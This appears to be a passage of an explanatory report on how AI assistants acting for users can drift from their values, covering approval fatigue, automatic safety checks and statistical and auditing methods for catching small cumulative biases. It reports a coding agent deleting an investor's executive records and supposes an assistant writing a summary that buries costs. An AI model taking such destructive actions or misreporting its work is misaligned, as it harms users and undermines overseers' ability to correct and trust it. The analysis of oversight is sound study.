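A user who stops approving each step and instead intervenes when something looks odd will probably catch a deleted folder, but is less likely to notice drift, because the errors behind it look like everything else the agent does.

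Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and used a model to work out who had made each meaningful decision. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A similar split in travel planning would be choosing a week in Lisbon and leaving the flights, hotel and restaurants to the assistant. Each prompt from an expert user set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, so the people best able to recognize a mistake had more work to check after each prompt.

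Users may not check much before they approve an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Most single actions are harmless, so even careful users might approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone can't distinguish these users from people who click without reading.

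Anthropic paid for a more direct test, in which 1,053 professional testers worked on a coding task and the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Testers who clicked quickly may have reached more requests, so fatigue might not explain the whole decline. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Still, most of them approved a dangerous command, which is much easier to object to than a slightly expensive taxi.

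Anthropic was arguing for its own product, a new default mode in which an automatic check approves or blocks each action in place of the user. The check stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. In October 2026, the company announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps for customers on several of its plans. The check mainly screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Those are reasonable things to stop, but they don't include booking a hotel that costs $15 more than the user would have liked. Users would therefore see fewer of the small decisions, and the check wouldn't screen for small errors about their values.

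In other data, users look less passive. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected real sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work after 50.2% of prompts. They did so even in sessions where the agent wrote all the code. This is compatible with a 97% approval rate, because people can approve each step and then object to the result. Together with the rejected plans, it suggests that people supervise better when they can see the work as a whole.

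In a survey described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding also agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. The survey can't establish which came first. When the researchers asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, 59% of the answers mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a way to see what it was doing, or a way to undo what it had done.

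All of this concerns code, where mistakes are easier to notice than in most of life. A program that does the wrong thing often fails a test or crashes. If an assistant declines too many dinner invitations, the person sees less of their friends that month and may assume everyone was busy.

### What would show an organization drifting

Suppose a retailer with 40 branches has an AI assistant answer customers' complaints at 20 of them, chosen at random, while the others wait a year. Before the assistant starts, both groups refund 62% of complaints. A year later, the branches that waited still refund 62% and those with the assistant refund 55%, although nobody decided to be stricter.

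The random choice would make it unlikely that different customers or a change of staff explained the gap. Showing that the retailer had drifted in the full sense would take two further checks, because managers might have noticed the stricter replies and approved of them, or might be pleased with the lower rate. Managers would have to find each reply acceptable when they read them one at a time, and the same managers would have to say, when they saw the yearly totals, that this wasn't how they wanted to treat customers. Their baseline would have to be fixed at what the company wanted before the assistant arrived.

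Neither the incident study nor the usage data includes such a comparison. A single agent ran the vending business, and there was no second business to compare it with. Anthropic's figures describe coding sessions but don't track the companies where they took place. Such a study may exist elsewhere, perhaps unpublished inside a company.

A company that makes an assistant the default for every employee has no group left to compare with. The health company Garner Health did this with Claude Code's automatic mode for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic. Access to usage data is another obstacle, because outsiders mostly depend on what AI companies choose to publish. Anthropic has run a pilot program in which three outside research institutions designed their own studies of how people use Claude. That helps, but logs of what the assistant did still wouldn't show how the organization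 made the same decisions before adopting it.

### Writing with suggestions

If the same system pushed many people the same way, a shared error could go further in a culture than in an organization before anyone objected. A culture has no equivalent of the few managers who might look at an organization's yearly total.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people from India and the United States complete writing tasks that drew on their own culture, with and without suggestions from an AI model. With the suggestions, Indian participants wrote in a more Western style, which changed both what they described and how they described it. American participants also saved more time with the suggestions than Indian participants did.

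The system only suggested words here, and the writers could ignore them. In the experiment by Matz and colleagues, ChatGPT's sorted catalogs had little effect on which films people chose, so this kind of influence isn't automatic. A half-finished sentence may be harder to ignore than the order of a list, because accepting the suggestion is less work than writing something else.

The main rival explanation is that participants accepted phrases they found slightly foreign in order to finish sooner. They might take more care over a letter to their grandmother. The comparison shows only what people write with the suggestions on the screen, so it doesn't establish that their own style has changed.

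It is a good example of a shared error, though. Errors that come from relying on the average user can cancel across users, but a model trained mainly on Western writing relies on an average that Indian users did little to shape, so its errors push them all in the same direction. The same suggestion may contain no error for an American, so a company that tested its product mostly on Americans would see that it saves time but could miss the error.

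Each writer also loses very little, as with the near-rational consumers whose small deviations can shift a whole economy. A blander description of a festival still describes the festival. The loss would be mostly in what Indian readers and writers have in common after several years of such descriptions, which is far beyond what an experiment with 118 people can measure.

### Words that spread into speech

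If people absorb a system's habits, the effect should appear even when they aren't using it. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) looked for this effect in podcasts and in 360,445 academic talks from the YouTube channels of 20,622 research institutions. The study focused on words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve".

To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, the researchers used a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words whose combined use had tracked that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. After the release, "delve" became more common than the mixture predicted. A placebo test, which typically repeats the calculation for words that should not have been affected, gave a p-value of 0.010, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. "Comprehend," "boast" and "swift" also became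 more frequent after the release.

Many academic talks follow a script, and some speakers will have drafted theirs with ChatGPT, so the talks may contain some AI writing read aloud. This explanation works less well for podcasts, where most people speak spontaneously, and the researchers treat the podcasts as the stricter test.

Speech may also have been becoming more academic anyway. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a separate study of unscripted spoken English, gives some reason to doubt this, because the scholarly-sounding words "understand" and "explore" became about 2% and 3% rarer in its data. A third explanation, that a speaker picked up "delve" from colleagues and never used ChatGPT, is harder to exclude. In that case, the system started the change and people spread it.

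The studies show ChatGPT's slight preference for certain words turning up in the unaided speech of a large group, probably without most of the speakers noticing. ChatGPT was not making decisions for the speakers or misreading their values. The studies are also weak evidence on whether such a change matters, since hardly anyone would mind a few more people saying "delve." It would take a different kind of study to show the same effect on, for example, how readily people forgive each other.

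### A ranked feed and the accounts people kept

A large field experiment has studied political opinions, which matter more than vocabulary. X, formerly Twitter, lets people see posts in chronological order or in an order chosen by an algorithm. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The experiment had 4,965 participants, 46% of them Democrats and 21% Republicans, according to PsyPost (2026).

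Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people more active on X. It also shifted their policy priorities and their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump in a conservative direction. Gauthier and his co-authors detected no effect on which party people identified with.

Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a reader's notes on the paper, published on Fabio Giglietto's site, explains that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists. They still followed those accounts after the switch, so the activists' posts kept appearing in the chronological feed.

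During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta switched off Facebook's algorithm for some users and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes, according to Bocconi University's account of the X study. This might be because the algorithm's influence lasts after it is switched off, in which case switching it off is a poor way to test whether it had influenced them.

The evidence that the effect lasts is less direct than the evidence that it exists. The researchers assigned people's feeds during the experiment, but people had chosen their earlier feeds themselves. Those who had preferred the chronological feed may have been easier to influence than those used to the algorithm, which could explain why opinions did not shift back when people left the algorithmic feed. Seven weeks may also be too short for opinions to shift back. The study covered one platform during one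 summer, when both the algorithm and the people posting were changing quickly, so another feed might shift opinions in a different direction or not at all.

The feed falls somewhere between a system that influences people and one that decides for them. It chose which posts people saw, out of far more than anyone could read, but left them to decide whom to follow and what to think. An assistant that picks the four kettles its user will look at plays a similar role. But the feed was ranked to hold people's attention rather than to identify what they care about, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often an assistant misreads someone.

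Turning off the algorithm is about as complete a correction as a user can make, but it did not change the list of accounts they followed. To undo the algorithm's effect on that list, users would have to go through the accounts one by one and work out which they would have followed without it.

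## Ways to measure and limit the total

To undo a drift, people need to know its size and direction. The X users who left the algorithmic feed had no estimate of these, and neither does the woman whose assistant overspends by $5,000 a year. The safeguard that companies offer most often is to have the user approve each action, but this would not give her that estimate.

### What approvals leave out

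Meta says that Muse cannot make a purchase or send an email without its user's approval, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*. Suppose the woman had to approve all 10,000 of her assistant's decisions, and rejected every one that missed her wishes by more than $20. She would reject fewer than one a year. Counting underspends as negative, the errors in her rejected decisions would make up about $6 of the $5,000 on average, and the rest would be in decisions she had approved.

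Her rejections would eventually show that the assistant leans toward overspending, because more of them would be for spending too much than for spending too little. But at that rate she would need about 70 years of rejections to be reasonably sure. It would take that long because she rejects only the decisions that cross her threshold. If she instead noted for each decision only whether the assistant had spent more or less than she would have, about 1,200 notes would be enough.

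Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes the same gap in general terms. People say what they want for a whole task, software requests permission for single operations, and the consequences build up in the outcomes. A record might contain 47 approvals and no information about what they led to. Huang's main example is a coding agent that deleted 1,206 executives' records from an investor's database after eight days of acceptable work. That failure was obvious, but the argument applies even better to drift, which has no such event to reveal the problem.

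One remedy Huang discusses is a proposal by Google DeepMind researchers that people delegate a task only if software can verify its outcome. That would work for a database, but most of what a personal assistant does would fail this requirement, because few people could write a test for whether a year of dinners and emails had gone the way they wanted.

A user who approves a wrong order by tapping "yes" may also find it harder to argue that the mistake was not theirs, as Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026) points out.

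### How many decisions it takes to find a bias

To measure the total error, someone can compare the assistant's choices with the person's own over many decisions. The assistant could let the person make a random tenth of its decisions. Before each one, it would record what it would have chosen, without showing the person. The difference between the two choices is the error in that decision.

Suppose she checks *n* decisions this way. Their average error will vary around the true bias *b* with a standard deviation of *s/√n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of a single error. By the usual convention, she concludes that there is a bias if the average is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero, which would happen by chance only 5% of the time if there were none. To have an 80% chance of crossing that line, she needs the true bias to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond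 it. So

*b = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√n*

and therefore

*n = (2.8 × s/b)²*

With *s* at $5 and *b* at $0.50, this comes to 28², or 784 decisions. If she decides 10% of 10,000 cases a year, she will reach that number in about nine months. At 5%, it will take about nineteen months.

| Bias per decision | Total over 10,000 decisions | Checked decisions needed | Time if she checks 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
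| $0.25 | $2,500 | 3,136 | About 3 years |
| $0.50 | $5,000 | 784 | About 9 months |
| $1 | $10,000 | 196 | About 10 weeks |
| $2 | $20,000 | 49 | Under 3 weeks |

A bias half as large does half the damage, but she has to check four times as many decisions to detect it, so a small enough bias would take more checks than anyone would be willing to do. Measuring a bias precisely takes even more checks than detecting it. After 784 checks with an average error of fifty cents, the yearly total could still plausibly be anywhere from about $1,500 to $8,500.

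The test is practical mainly because the hidden record of the assistant's choice lets her compare both choices on the same decision. Without it, she could only compare her average spending on the decisions she made with the assistant's average on the others, and those averages would also reflect price differences between purchases, such as a flight and a bus ticket. If the amounts varied by $30 from one decision to the next, she would need about 31,000 unaided decisions, which would take 31 years.

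*s* includes her own inconsistency. If she chooses a taxi on Monday and the bus on Tuesday in identical circumstances, some of the gap between her choices and the assistant's comes from her. If this added another $5 of independent variation to each comparison, the number of checks needed would double to 1,568.

Her unaided choices may also be biased, since nobody gives full attention to three extra decisions a day. If she overspends by eighty cents when she decides for herself, the test will show the assistant spending thirty cents less than she does. That is a fair reason to keep the assistant, but she wouldn't learn from the test that the assistant still overspends by fifty cents.

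Someone also has to choose the right thing to measure. A test of spending won't show whether the assistant is letting her lose touch with her brother. She could track more things, but if she tested twenty at the 5% level, she should expect about one false alarm even if the assistant had no bias in any of them.

Checking 784 decisions at thirty seconds each would take her six and a half hours, worth about $131 at her $20 an hour. By her own valuation, the bias costs her only about $120 a year, so the test would be worthwhile only if she kept the corrected assistant for more than a year or if the extra spending harmed her more than that valuation implies. If she suspects that the assistant overvalues her time, telling it what an hour is worth to her would be much quicker. Random checks are more useful for errors that neither she nor the assistant has identified.

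Detecting an error that many users share requires much less of each user. If a million people each made one decision unaided, the assistant's developer could pool the results and detect a shared bias of about 1.4 cents. The developer would also have to check groups of users separately to catch errors that cancel out in the overall figure.

### Charts that keep a running total

A single test after 784 decisions works for someone who can wait. Testing every week with the same 5% rule would produce many more false alarms, and averaging over the whole period would dilute a bias that appeared recently, perhaps after a software update.

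Factories have a similar problem when a machine starts to overfill every bottle slightly. Their older control charts flag any single result more than three standard deviations from the target. For the woman's assistant, such a chart would flag about one in 370 checked decisions with no bias and one in 353 with a fifty-cent bias, a difference too small to be of practical use.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a better tool for small, lasting shifts in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). His cumulative-sum chart adds each new error to a running total, subtracts a small allowance and never lets the total fall below zero:

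*new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + error − allowance)*

The usual allowance is half the bias one wants to catch, which is 25 cents for the woman. If the first three checked decisions have errors of +$4, −$6 and +$3, the total goes to $3.75, then zero, then $2.75. If the assistant is unbiased, the allowance pulls the total down by 25 cents per decision on average, so it keeps returning to zero. With a fifty-cent bias, the total rises by 25 cents per decision on average.

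Suppose she sets the alarm at $195. By a standard approximation, an unbiased assistant would trigger a false alarm about once in 10,000 checked decisions, or once in ten years if she checks 1,000 a year. A fifty-cent bias would trigger the alarm after about 600 checked decisions on average, or seven months. A $2 bias would trigger it after about 110, or just under six weeks. She would need a second chart to catch underspending, and running both would double the rate of false alarms.

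The chart also shows roughly when the bias began, because the total usually starts its final climb soon afterward. She could then check whether she had changed a setting that week.

This works only if the target stays fixed. If software replaced the target each month with the previous month's average, a constant bias would soon count as normal. The chart also still requires checked decisions, so she distributes her six and a half hours differently but saves little of that time.

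### How accountants treat small errors

Accountants have long dealt with sums of small errors. An error in a company's accounts is material if it would probably change the judgment of a reasonable person who relied on them. As a rule of thumb, many companies treated errors under 5% as immaterial.

*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), rejects relying only on percentage thresholds to decide whether accounting errors are material. It describes a company whose errors together overstated its profit by 4%. Managers and the auditor had concluded that the accounts were acceptable because no single item was off by more than 5%. The bulletin says that companies must consider each error separately and all of them together, and that an immaterial error can become material if it recurs for several years. SEC staff bulletins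 are not formal rules, but they show how the staff apply the disclosure laws.

The staff also warned against letting errors offset one another. If a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same large amount, its profit is correct but its accounts are still misleading. Similarly, if an assistant spends $5,000 too much of a household's money on taxis and $5,000 too little on presents, the bank balance will still be correct, and a person who watches only the balance will miss both errors.

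The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) dealt with errors that build up over time. In its example, a company overstates what it owes by $20 a year for five years. Companies had two ways of measuring such an error. The "rollover" method counts only the $20 that arose in the current year, while the "iron curtain" method counts the full $100 now in the balance.

| Year | Rollover | Iron curtain |
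|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | $20 | $40 |
| 3 | $20 | $60 |
| 4 | $20 | $80 |
| 5 | $20 | $100 |

With a hypothetical materiality threshold of $50, the iron curtain method would flag the error in the third year, but the rollover method would never flag it. The rollover method effectively uses a moving baseline, because it starts from last year's balance with the error still in it.

Waiting also makes the error harder to correct. If the company corrects the full $100 in the fifth year, that year's expenses will look $80 too low, because $80 of the correction belongs to earlier years. According to the SEC staff, some companies had concluded from this kind of difficulty that the error should stay on their books forever. The staff answered that if the $80 is material, the company should correct the earlier years' figures too, even though the error was immaterial in each of them.

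The iron curtain method can also miss errors. If the company quietly removed the $80 during the fifth year and made no new error, the balance would be right and the method would show no problem, although that year's expenses would be wrong by $80. The staff therefore want companies to use both methods and correct the accounts if either shows a material error.

Suppose the woman corrects her assistant after four years. This year's error falls to zero, but her savings are still about $20,000 lower than they would have been. She needs the yearly figure to judge whether the assistant now understands her, and the total to decide what to do about the flat she was saving for.

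*International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), the UK Financial Reporting Council's text of the international standard ISA 450, sets a related rule for auditors. They must list every error they find unless it is "clearly trivial", which means much smaller than material and inconsequential even when added to the others. If there is any doubt, the error goes on the list. Auditors must then judge whether the uncorrected errors are material, individually or together.

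Setting the threshold for recording an error far below the threshold for objecting to it captures much more of the total. In the woman's case, a list of errors above $20 captures about $6 of the $5,000. A list of errors above $1, in either direction, would capture all but about $11.

The FRC standard also has auditors estimate errors they have not seen. They project the errors in a sample to all the transactions it came from, and if the errors on their list are close to a material total, they consider whether undetected ones could push it over. They also look for a common cause, such as a mistaken assumption that the company has applied widely. A person who found that their assistant had booked one overpriced taxi would likewise do well to check whether the same mistake affected flights and deliveries.

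The comparison with accounting does not hold for what counts as an error. The standard defines a misstatement as the difference between the figure a company reported and the one its accounting rules require. No rules specify how warm an email to a brother should be, and the person may not know either. Accounts do contain estimates and matters of judgment, such as the likely cost of a lawsuit, and the SEC's staff advise special care in adding those to exact figures. But an auditor can still check whether an estimate is reasonable by a standard the company did not set. The assistant's decisions have to be judged by the woman's own values, and living with the assistant may change those values.

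The bulletins also concern errors that someone has already found and chosen to leave alone. They stop a company from dismissing a known $20 error every year, but the woman doesn't know about her fifty cents. To find it, she would have to check a sample, which companies pay outside auditors to do. The SEC's staff accept that cost counts and quote a former chairman's remark that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds." A person who spends $131 of her time to find a $120 loss is close to making that mistake.

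### Summaries and spending limits

The cheapest proposal is a monthly summary of patterns in the assistant's decisions. The assistant would report how much it had spent and on what, how often it had booked somewhere new, and whom it had turned down, next to the same figures from before the person had an assistant. Reading the summary for five minutes a month would take an hour a year, or $20 of the woman's time.

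The evidence that summaries help is indirect. Claude Code users reject whole plans far more often than single actions, which fits the idea that people judge better when they see the work as a whole. Nobody seems to have tested whether a monthly summary helps people notice that an assistant has misread one of their values.

Totals are also hard to interpret because spending changes for ordinary reasons. If the woman's spending normally varies by $600 from month to month, she would need about 16 months of statements to be reasonably sure of a $417 monthly rise. That is slower than checking 10% of decisions, though it takes far less effort. Even then, she couldn't tell from the statements whether the assistant, higher prices or a new hobby had caused the increase.

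Letting the assistant write the summary adds another risk. An assistant that overvalues her time might, in good faith, open with the 200 hours it saved her and put the cost at the bottom. She would be safer choosing the summary's categories herself before the assistant starts.

A limit on the total requires even less attention than a summary. In November 2026, an AI agent in the UK bought nine small pizzas in a trial supervised by the Financial Conduct Authority. Its mandate from Lloyds Bank set a maximum for each transaction and another for each month. Media Drum World contrasts the agent with Muse, which pays with the customer's own card and has no built-in ceiling. The transaction limit works like the woman's $20 threshold and has the same weakness. The monthly limit applies to the sum, however the spending is divided.

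A monthly limit has to be close to the woman's usual spending to catch drift, though. A limit $417 above her usual spending would stop the biased assistant in about half of all months, but it would also stop an unbiased one about three months a year, because some months are expensive. If she got tired of the interruptions and raised the limit, it would no longer catch the drift. A limit on total spending also wouldn't stop the assistant from shifting her money between categories, such as from restaurants to taxis.

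### Learning from unaided choices

A second proposal is for the assistant to learn a person's tastes only from choices they made without it. In the earlier restaurant example, this kept a one-point error from growing. The experiments in which models inherited a drifted record also suggest that this would help. Neither result comes from a product that learns this way.

The assistant could also learn from the decisions the woman makes to test it, so the same six and a half hours would serve both purposes. Its software would have to label who made each choice and pick the cases at random. If people kept only the decisions they enjoyed, the assistant would learn a lot about their taste in music but nothing about how they handle their insurance.

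Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment suggests that an assistant may not need much data of this kind, because 13 past choices were enough to improve an agent's predictions. Rare decisions are harder to handle. Someone who eats out ten times a month and chooses unaided on a tenth of those evenings provides 12 examples a year. If their true share of new restaurants is 30%, an estimate from 12 evenings will typically miss it by 13 percentage points. Using that estimate to correct a one-point error would introduce a much larger random error, so the assistant would do better to ask.

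### Exploration that the user sets

If a person values a pattern across many choices, such as variety, they could set that pattern directly. They might tell the assistant to choose somewhere new on 30% of evenings, or to include one newspaper they don't normally read. The assistant then has a target for the whole month and no longer gains by predicting the person's most likely choice every night. Trying new places also shows whether the person would still like something else, which a record of familiar places can't show.

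Some findings support this, though none comes from a trial of such a setting. Song and colleagues showed mathematically that a little randomness in what an algorithm offers can help people with unusual tastes, as long as they make the final choice. In the shopping experiment by Priyanshu and colleagues, a numerical limit worked better than a general request for something cheap, which suggests that agents may follow "30%" more closely than "be adventurous".

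But people may set the number to match who they would like to be. Someone who believes they try new restaurants half the time, but does so on only 30% of evenings, would end up at new restaurants more often than they like. A few months of records from before they used the assistant would be a better guide than their own estimate. Exploration is also a poor idea where a bad result lasts, such as when an assistant tries out a new tone on an old friend.

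### Limits on personal data

The last proposal restricts which facts about a person the assistant may use for a given decision. Of the four proposals, it has the best experimental support for reducing one specific error. When researchers withheld users' financial information from shopping agents, the gap between the flights the agents recommended to richer and poorer users almost disappeared.

Regulators already recommend such limits for privacy reasons. A paper by four UK regulators advises businesses to give agents data on a need-to-know basis, as they would with employees, according to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*. William Malcolm is an executive director at the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026), he similarly suggests that people start by giving an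 agent limited access, check which permissions are permanent, and learn how to edit or delete what it remembers.

Withholding data can make other errors worse, because the assistant then relies more on data about the average user. The earlier estimate of $21 for an hour of the woman's time gave her own data 90% of the weight. If she blocked enough records to lower that weight to 50%, the estimate would rise to $25 and the error would be five times as large. Blocking a fact helps if it misleads the assistant, as the golf photos did, but does harm if it is informative, and she would have to understand the mistake already to know which. A developer could find out by switching off one kind of data at a time and comparing the results with users' unaided choices.

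### What the UK's consumer regulator says

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer and competition law in the UK. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026), it predicts real benefits from AI systems that act for people, including lower prices and help for those who lack the time or confidence to compare tariffs. It also warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", mainly meaning that a business could use what it knows about customers to steer them towards products that suit the business better.

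The CMA treats honest mistakes as a separate risk, and notes that faithful agents can make them too. It comes closest to discussing drift in a passage on over-reliance. People who delegate for a long time may become less able to detect errors, or a mismatch with their own preferences, unless the system has clear boundaries, prompts and ways to override it. The CMA offers no measurements of this risk.

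The CMA uses an imaginary agent that manages someone's shopping, subscriptions and household bills to illustrate the safeguards it has in mind. One danger it lists is that the agent switches the customer to a deal that doesn't reflect their preferences. The agent would have to ask before any high-risk action and disclose its limitations and incentives. The business would keep thorough logs, watch performance and complaints, and make clear who is liable if the agent goes beyond its instructions.

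Most of these measures would catch a disastrous change of energy supplier but miss a fifty-cent bias, because no single decision in the woman's year is high-risk, the assistant never exceeds its instructions, and she has nothing to complain about. The logs are the exception, because somebody could use them to calculate the total. The CMA also tells businesses to monitor errors, bias and unintended outcomes in real use. A company could reasonably take that to include totals, although the advice doesn't mention them.

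Customers' reactions may push companies to fix conspicuous mistakes first. *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin of recent work by the CMA and three other regulators, cites a survey in which 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but if even some of them would leave, a company has a strong reason to fix the errors they notice and much less reason to look for the others.

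Before Meta's AI assistant, Muse, launched in Britain on 24 November 2026, the CMA had Meta change its terms, which now commit it to "reasonable skill and care" in providing the service. LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* reports that the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the regulator now needed to look carefully at how Muse works in practice. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) describes as a way to scrutinize the technology, the user experience and feedback.

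Feedback will reveal little about errors too small for users to notice. Meta could learn more by comparing Muse's hidden choices with the choices users make themselves. With millions of users, it could do this by asking each of them to make a single decision unaided.
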